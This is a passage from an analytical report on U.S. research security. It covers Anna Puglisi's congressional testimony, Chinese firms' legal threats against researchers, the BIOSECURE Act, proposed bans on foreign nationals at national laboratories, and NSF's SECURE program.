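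Puglisi told the committee that Georgetown had promised support and then refused to indemnify her for the cost of her defence. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, called any such insinuation false. According to National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats* (2024), Murdick wrote after the hearing that CSET and Georgetown stood fully behind the report and would defend it if the letters led to legal action. He wrote that Puglisi had hired her own lawyer and declined Georgetown's help, but that the university's offer to represent her in any litigation still stood.

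Both accounts can be true. Georgetown was offering its own lawyers for a lawsuit, while Puglisi seems to have wanted it to pay for hers. As National Review pointed out, a university's interests can differ from its researcher's, so the researcher may want separate counsel. An offer to defend a lawsuit also doesn't cover the cost of hiring a lawyer to answer a letter.

Puglisi also wrote that the report met "scathing opposition" inside CSET despite five peer reviewers and a clean fact check. She said that a colleague called some of its points a "dog-whistle" and that the internal criticism was curiously similar to the companies' complaints. The similarity proves little, since a sceptical reviewer and a hostile lawyer would look for the same weak points. She added that CSET had asked her to remove criticism of Western financial databases. At least some of that criticism survived. According to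 the published summary, PitchBook, Refinitiv and Crunchbase cover Chinese companies less fully than the sources she used.

The day after the hearing, BGI told National Review that the report had distorted public financial information and wrongly described BGI as government-controlled. It also suggested, without giving any basis, that Puglisi was connected to either the committee or BGI's main competitor. It didn't directly address the legal threat.

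Neither company had sued by then, and no suit appears to have followed. CSET still had the report on its website in 2026. Puglisi continued to write about Chinese genomics in *China's Biotechnology Goals* (2024). Senator Mike Lee raised the threat with her at the 2025 hearing.

### What the House committee heard

The hearing on 19 September 2024 was about Chinese companies' use of American courts. Puglisi said that she, like the individual researchers and small businesses she had described in earlier testimony, was up against the resources of a nation state. She warned that people would "temper their words" if the legal threats continued. When Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, asked whether other researchers had become less willing to pursue the subject, she said she believed so but gave no examples.

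Legal threats may have affected Puglisi's own statement. The committee's websites carry two versions, one more cautious than the other. In the blunter version, China's scientific and business collaborations "are designed for one purpose", while in the other they "seem to be designed for one overarching purpose". BGI's "ties" to the government become "apparent ties". Neither version includes an explanation for the changes, but they are what one would expect from someone who had received a letter alleging defamation.

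Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, asked what universities could do to protect researchers, and Puglisi answered that honouring the indemnity clause "would be a good start". Khanna saw the matter as more about free speech than about China, and offered to contact Georgetown. He said that if BGI thought the paper was wrong, it could publish five things saying so.

The other cases came from the members and from Jamil Jaffer, who runs the National Security Institute at George Mason University. The House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics* (2024), records that the chip maker YMTC had sued the researcher Roslyn Layton for calling it a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had said the same thing six months before. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described how the carmaker BYD sued Scott Paul, head of a manufacturing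 alliance, for saying that the Communist Party controlled the company. Paul spent years in court and lost his insurance. Other people had settled under confidentiality agreements and could no longer discuss their cases, which is one reason nobody knows how many such cases there are.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, said that these companies were not independent actors. Jill Goldenziel, a law and security scholar at the National Defense University, was more careful, saying that more research was needed to know whether Beijing systematically backs the suits and that many may be ordinary business litigation. Her caution seems right, at least for BGI, which faced a bill that could shut it out of a market and so had its own reasons to attack a damaging report.

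### How a losing claim can still work

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. On matters of public concern, American courts generally require the plaintiff to prove the statement false, although Krishnamoorthi said that the defendant must prove it true. The courts' rule favors researchers, but the cost of litigation works against them.

A researcher who spends $300,000 defending a lawsuit over a report normally loses that money even if she wins, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. Taking the report down costs her no money. A large company can afford to lose the suit, and if it only wants the report gone, a letter costing a few hours of legal fees may be enough. Much of the expense of a lawsuit comes from discovery, when each side demands the other's documents and questions witnesses under oath. Chinese companies have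 an extra advantage in discovery because they can demand an American's files while citing Chinese secrecy law to withhold their own.

Anti-SLAPP laws (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation") typically let a defendant sued for speaking on a public issue ask for early dismissal, and put discovery on hold in the meantime. The plaintiff must then show that the claim could succeed. If the plaintiff can't, the judge dismisses the case and often orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. Many states have such laws, but their strength varies and they don't always apply in federal court. In *Abbas v. Foreign Policy Group* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that federal judges there could not use the District of Columbia's version. YMTC sued Layton in federal court in Washington.

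Goldenziel endorsed an anti-SLAPP proposal that a Professor Zambrano had submitted to the committee, because it protected speech while preserving due process. Jaffer wanted to go further, proposing stricter requirements for complaints from foreign-controlled companies, dismissal if those companies withhold evidence, and triple damages for defendants who win. He would also have given researchers a share of the money from sanctions that their work helped bring about. That last idea looks like a mistake, because a researcher who earns money when the government punishes a company has a financial reason to accuse it, and the company's lawyers would point that out.

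Companies outside China also sue or threaten researchers and publishers. Law360's *Defamation Litigation Roundup* reports that a judge spared researchers from a suit that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary had brought over their work on talc. Some threats end when a lawyer answers them. Techdirt, a technology news site, says that several publications gave in to demands from Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had linked to hacking. Techdirt refused, a digital rights group wrote a letter on its behalf, and it never heard from Appin again. A lawyer's reply may be more useful to someone in Puglisi's position than a new statute, since an anti-SLAPP motion is available only after somebody sues.

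Companies need some remedy against false claims. A false claim that the Chinese military controls a firm can drive away its customers and put it on a government blacklist, and publishing a rebuttal won't necessarily undo that. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican, asked whether Congress could deny Chinese plaintiffs standing to sue. A later case suggests why it shouldn't. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the Chinese drug contractor WuXi AppTec on its list of Chinese military companies. WuXi won a preliminary injunction in August and came off the list in November (Zhang 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). The Pentagon can still put it back, but a judge found enough in WuXi's case to stop the government temporarily. A ban on Chinese plaintiffs would have kept the court from hearing that case.

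### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act has made the Pentagon's list more important. The Act bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from contracting with anyone who uses that equipment or those services to carry out a federal contract. It also restricts federal grants. These companies can still operate in the United States, but many private customers do enough federal business to drop them anyway.

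The first House bill dates from January 2024, more than three months before Puglisi's report, and BGI protested against it that month. Early versions named five Chinese firms, including BGI, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The House passed the bill on 9 September 2024, ten days before the hearing. It then stalled, partly over whether the targeted companies had a fair chance to contest their treatment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025).

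Congress revived it as Section 851 of the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The final text names no companies. It automatically covers biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's 1260H list and has the White House budget office (OMB) lead a process for identifying others. This partly addresses Puglisi's warning to the committee about "whack-a-mole", in which there is always another company to deal with. She wanted policy to address China's system as a whole. The Act still targets individual companies, but adding one no longer requires a new law.

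Leaving out the names did little to help BGI, because the Pentagon's June 2026 list includes BGI Group and its subsidiaries. BGI Group (2026) denied contributing to military-civil fusion and repeated that it is privately owned.

The Act is law, but its main prohibition will not take effect immediately. OMB must publish its first list by 18 December 2026. Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) sets out the steps after that: 180 days for guidance, up to a year to rewrite the federal purchasing rules, and 60 more days before the ban applies to companies on the Pentagon's list. If officials use all the time allowed, the ban will take effect around August 2028.

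The Department of Homeland Security acted against BGI sooner, under a different law. On 28 October 2026 it announced a ban on imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI over alleged ties to forced labour in Xinjiang, and the ban took effect the next day. BGI denies using forced labour, Tang (2026) reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. The ban can keep out sequencing machines, but Puglisi had warned in her report that trade measures probably couldn't correct all the imbalances in biotechnology, because the field relies on know-how and accumulated genomic data.

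## The 2025 testimony on the national laboratories, and what Congress did next

On 20 February 2025, with Republicans in control of the Senate, Energy Committee chair Mike Lee held a hearing on whether citizens of China and other adversary countries should work in DOE's laboratories at all. Puglisi, by then a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, testified alongside two former DOE under secretaries. This appears to be her most recent testimony to Congress.

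Section 3112 of the 2025 defence authorisation act had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories and related plants unless they had a waiver. Section 436 of that year's intelligence authorisation bill would have applied a similar ban to the national laboratories generally, with the energy secretary able to grant waivers where the benefits outweighed the risks. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved it 17 to 0, but it never became law. According to *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), Lee blamed opposition from the Energy Committee's previous chairman.

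Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, wanted to revive the ban. He said that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign scientists who were in the laboratories in a year were Chinese or Russian, and that American scientists got nothing comparable in return. The Washington Free Beacon traces both numbers to a 2024 count by the Intelligence Committee, which was of foreign citizens, not scientists. The numbers don't show how many of these people had access to anything sensitive.

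### How Puglisi would judge a collaboration

In her written statement, *Examining Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Puglisi offered a way to decide individual cases. She still believed in open science but thought officials should stop assuming that every collaboration is good until proven otherwise.

Puglisi would ask separately whether a collaboration benefits the researcher, the institution, and the government and taxpayers who fund it. A scientist may gain prestige, cheap labour or access to equipment while the laboratory loses data, ideas or a patent.

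Officials would then screen the people and organisations involved, for both laboratory access and funding. They would look for foreign ownership or control, legal trouble, foreign money (including in-kind help), and ties to malign talent programs or other conflicts of commitment. They would check whether the person would have access to sensitive equipment, supplies or data, whether the work could make a supply chain dependent on another country, and whether anyone involved had ties to organisations on government lists. They would also check patents, for instance to see whether someone had filed abroad without naming the DOE collaborators.

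In a hypothetical case, a Chinese postdoctoral researcher wants to spend a year at a DOE laboratory testing battery electrolytes, and her university will pay her salary. Her American host clearly benefits, because he gets a skilled colleague without paying her. The laboratory gets papers and perhaps a patent, but she will also see its records of failed electrolyte recipes. Whether taxpayers benefit depends on who ends up making the batteries, which nobody can know yet.

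The screening raises more doubts without resolving them. Her university is state-owned, like most in China, and is paying her. She has never joined a talent program. Her former professor once patented joint work in China without naming an American partner, but she had no part in it. Puglisi's list doesn't weight these facts, so one careful reviewer could refuse her and another could admit her on condition that the laboratory pays her and keeps the failed recipes locked away. That condition would matter because, as Puglisi told Senator Jim Risch, what gets stolen is often the slow, expensive part of basic research, including the knowledge of what doesn't work.

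Puglisi thought that case-by-case checks would fall short without a national program. Agencies can reasonably accept different levels of risk, she wrote, but they should all start with the same information. She proposed a national centre to collect it from open sources and help researchers, universities and laboratories make decisions. The centre would be part of the government or a federally funded research centre, and would work with the intelligence agencies without being one of them. That separation seems sensible because universities need information they can read without a security clearance and discuss with the researcher concerned. In the invented case, the centre could tell the laboratory about the professor's patents, but it could not say how much they should count against his former student.

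Her "precheck" proposal is named after the airport lane for vetted travellers. The United States and like-minded countries would agree on standards for visiting scientists and students, and on a way to verify that members follow them. Collaborations among members would then get faster approval. In her spoken statement she offered this to "those that agree to those parameters", which could include individuals from anywhere. The written version limits it to member countries, their institutions and their researchers, so it probably wouldn't help the Chinese postdoc.

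The verification matters because faster approval for allies is safe only if they also control who enters their laboratories. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science laboratories in the first Trump administration, said that Chinese visitors had gone to a laboratory in Germany to obtain technology that an American laboratory had invented and shared with its German partners.

The last part of the program was sustained funding for scientists, facilities and technical workers without degrees. Puglisi also wanted agencies to have the resources to vet the research they fund, but she didn't estimate what any of this would cost.

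### A ban with waivers or the existing controls

Dabbar wanted DOE to refuse Chinese visitors and employees by default. Under the department's existing order, he said, officials could approve them, and he had heard that much of this authority had passed from headquarters to the laboratories. He wanted only the under secretaries to be able to approve such cases, with a list of waivers for the committee to inspect, and he supported extending the weapons-laboratory ban to all the laboratories.

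Cotton added that laboratories compete for talent and prestige, and that a person one laboratory rejects can apply to another. Dabbar recalled a Chinese citizen who had used a job at a DOE laboratory to get into an important quantum project at another federal agency. This weakness is at least as strong a reason for shared records as for a ban.

Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, defended the controls DOE already had, including the risk matrix that Puglisi had praised in 2023. The department's Research, Technology, and Economic Security office, which opened during Richmond's tenure, reviews grants and loans for foreign ties. If a laboratory's leaders and its counterintelligence officers disagreed about a visitor, the case went to Richmond, and she said that no worrying cases had reached her. This could mean that the system worked or, as Dabbar suspected, that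 people below her were settling cases too easily.

Richmond also said that 88 percent of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after five years and 81 percent after ten, so a ban would turn away many people who were likely to stay. Senator Angus King thought the greater risk might lie in universities, which have no counterintelligence staff of their own and which a laboratory ban would not cover.

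The invented postdoc would fare differently under the three approaches. Dabbar would refuse her unless a senior official signed a waiver. Richmond named battery science among the high-risk fields, so her matrix would flag the postdoc's subject, and the laboratory would set controls accordingly. Puglisi would look at the postdoc's history and funding as well as her subject.

Puglisi neither endorsed nor opposed a ban at the hearing, and no senator asked her about one. Lee asked Dabbar about a ban, while King asked Dabbar about a total ban and Richmond about the downsides of excluding talent. Puglisi repeated her warning against "closing our doors" and told Senator John Hickenlooper that policy should focus on behaviour. She also told Senator David McCormick that with some collaborations "we can't get to yes". The record lists written follow-up answers from Dabbar and Richmond but none from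 her.

Part of her argument nevertheless supports the ban more than it supports her own scheme. She repeated that Chinese law can compel citizens to share information, and when Lee cited the legal threats against Puglisi, she agreed that the pressure on Chinese citizens in the laboratories could be immense. If that is the main danger, a clean personal record offers little protection, because the state can pressure someone who has done nothing wrong. Puglisi never explained how a reviewer should account for this, which is the biggest gap in her scheme.

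Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, saw a more immediate risk. He said the administration had laid off 1,800 DOE employees the week before, some with high-level clearances. Financial distress is probably the leading sign that someone is open to recruitment, so he thought the government had just created targets for China. Richmond said she had recently received a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work in China.

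Lee disputed the numbers, saying the department had dismissed fewer than 700 people overall and fewer than 50 at the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, mostly from administrative jobs. If he was right, the danger is much smaller, but Heinrich's reasoning still holds for any dismissed specialist. That reasoning also follows from Puglisi's emphasis on know-how, which an American can sell as easily as a foreigner can.

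### The laboratory ban since the hearing

In March 2025 Cotton, Lee and three other Republican senators introduced the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all the national laboratories, for both day visits and long assignments. The ban would also cover the laboratories' information and technology, so it would presumably apply to people who use their equipment remotely. It would exempt permanent residents of the United States, whereas DOE's existing orders, as Dabbar described them to King, are based on citizenship.

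To grant a waiver, the energy secretary would have to consult DOE's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official, then certify that the benefits outweigh the security and economic risks. The secretary would also have to explain the reasons to six congressional committees within 30 days. The ban would start on the day the bill became law, with no transition period for people already at work.

The bill has not passed. In June 2026, Senator Lee's office said that Democrats on the Energy Committee were blocking it (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*). A House version followed on 13 August and went to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026*, 2026).

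Congress did tighten access to the most sensitive sites again. The 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, includes new restrictions on entry by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In January 2026, Cotton and other Republican senators asked DOE to go further and keep Chinese citizens away from the Genesis Mission, the department's project to build a combined AI and supercomputing platform for science, according to MeriTalk.

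In June, Cotton and Lee sent the energy secretary a letter with more detailed figures, which the Office of Senator Lee (2026) published. In the 2025 fiscal year, Chinese citizens made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories, held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures are more useful than the 8,000, because an employee and a day visitor pose different risks. But sixteen months after the hearing, the senators still had to ask how many Chinese citizens, if any, had access to controlled technologies, which was the number that mattered most to their case.

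The only evidence of how a ban with waivers works comes from the weapons laboratories. Jeremy Ison, chief of staff to DOE's under secretary for science, told a House committee in July 2026 that everyone covered by Section 3112 at the three laboratories had lost access except three people with waivers (Ison 2026, *Protecting American Innovation*). He didn't say how many people had lost access. Dabbar had presented waivers as a source of flexibility, and other laboratories, which do less sensitive work, might grant more of them, but a scientist planning a career couldn't count on getting one.

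Ison also warned that "blanket prohibitions" could harm American science, so the Trump administration's own energy department was resisting the kind of rule that Cotton and Lee wanted and preferred closer vetting. DOE has added a questionnaire for foreign visitors, updated the risk matrix, and in higher-risk fields may ask researchers it funds to disclose up to ten years of foreign connections. Its funding reviews now cover talent programs, foreign money, patents that move abroad and ties to listed organisations. These criteria closely match Puglisi's list, including some of the wording. DOE's review office predates her testimony, so her list was probably more a summary of good practice that she wanted to see everywhere than a new idea for the department.

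Another bill, the House Intelligence Committee's authorisation bill for 2027, would deny intelligence funds to any national laboratory that doesn't restrict access for citizens of designated countries, ExecutiveGov reported. This is weaker than the GATE Act, at least on paper, because a laboratory could avoid the rule by giving up the funds.

### New conditions on university research

Congress has been more cautious about universities. The House pushed for the SAFE Research Act, which would have barred federal grants to researchers with ties to a "hostile foreign entity". According to Zhang (2025), researchers would have stayed ineligible for five years after cutting those ties, unless they did so within 90 days of the law's passage. Negotiators left the proposal out of the 2026 defence act. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that they also dropped a Senate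 proposal to stop universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with certain foreign entities. Negotiators kept a milder rule for another year. It restricts Pentagon funding for fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions and allows waivers.

The American Physical Society and the main university associations had opposed the SAFE Research Act. The Association of American Universities (AAU) argued that the act's definitions were so broad that universities would have had to end all dealings with many foreign institutions to keep their federal funding. It also objected to collecting details of conferences, mentoring, personal travel and gifts of any size without a clear account of how officials would use the information.

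The law never took effect, so nobody can measure any harm it would have done. The closest evidence is the drop in publications after the NIH investigations and the reluctance of many scientists of Chinese descent to apply for federal grants. Both concern the effects of suspicion and investigation, so they support the universities' warning about a chilling effect better than their complaint about paperwork. They also suggest that a badly drafted rule could drive away the researchers Puglisi wants to keep.

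Since then the agencies have gone further on their own. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that during the 2027 fiscal year it would bar the use of its grants for collaboration with organisations on government restricted lists. *Protecting American Innovation* (Keiser, 2026) reports that senior researchers on NSF grants also could not hold posts with those organisations or take money from them. A named list is much easier to follow than a broad definition of hostility, though a university still has to track changes to the list. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, and that some began cutting those ties.

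Congress may do more in the 2027 defence act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by 15 October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### SECURE and the proposed information centre

The closest equivalent to Puglisi's information centre is SECURE, an NSF program that Congress ordered in the CHIPS and Science Act. Its two parts are the SECURE Center, which tracks risks and trains researchers, and SECURE Analytics, which studies patterns of risk and builds software for checking potential partners. Rebecca Keiser, NSF's chief of research security, told the House committee that the program's weekly briefings reached thousands of people and that the first version of the software, ARGUS, was due that month. The Hoover Institution, where Puglisi was a fellow,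 runs part of the program.

SECURE is outside the intelligence agencies, as Puglisi wanted, but universities run it. It has $67 million over five years, mostly for the University of Washington and Texas A&M. That is a little over $13 million a year to serve every university and research company in the country. In February 2025, Puglisi called SECURE Analytics a good start but also wrote that efforts to collect such information were too small, and the budget supports her criticism.

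The program has since become a partisan issue. In March 2026 NSF received a letter asking it to review SECURE because of security concerns that the House Select Committee on China (2026) had identified, and to consider turning the centre into a national research security centre. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published a letter urging NSF to continue the program. A national centre sounds closer to Puglisi's proposal, but starting again would delay a tool that universities were about to get.

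The precheck lane has made less progress. Keiser mentioned talks with allies, including through the G7, on common approaches to research security, but she did not mention a precheck lane or a system for verifying that members follow the rules. NSF is working with 14 departments and agencies on a single certificate for universities' research security programs. That would reduce paperwork for U.S. universities but would not speed up a collaboration with, say, a British laboratory.

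### Enforcement, staff and budgets

The July 2026 hearing, before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also produced the fullest recent figures on enforcement. *Protecting American Innovation* (Valdez, 2026) reports that NIH had received more than 700 allegations since 2018 and found possible breaches of its rules in 273 cases. NIH took 55 of the more serious cases to the Justice Department and its parent department's inspector general, and the government recovered about $39.6 million. NSF had terminated 20 grants, suspended 72 and, by its own count, recovered or protected more than $20 million.

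These totals measure undisclosed ties and misused money, not how much technology reached China. NIH's trend is more informative. Allegations peaked in 2018 and 2019 and then fell substantially, while the share that institutions themselves reported rose from just over 10 percent to more than half. Patricia Valdez, who leads this work at NIH, credited better oversight and awareness of the rules. That is plausible, especially given the rise in self-reporting, but allegations may also have fallen because some researchers stopped working with China or applying for grants.

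At the hearing, Democratic Representative Jill Tokuda asked how the agencies could carry out Congress's instructions after cuts to their budgets and staff, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*. Representative Kathy Castor, also a Democrat, objected to the abrupt termination of the National Science Board, which had overseen NSF. At a House Science hearing in December 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren had argued more broadly that the destruction of American science would hand leadership to China in ways that research security couldn't prevent, AIP reported.

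The cuts had also affected research security. NSF's research security office had eight people before the Trump administration began and lost nearly half of them in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Research Security Office Working to Rebuild After Staff Losses*. Its workload is growing. NSF began reviewing quantum research proposals for national security risks in 2025, extended the reviews to many of its technology programs in 2026, and plans to add other critical fields from late in fiscal year 2027, "as resources permit".
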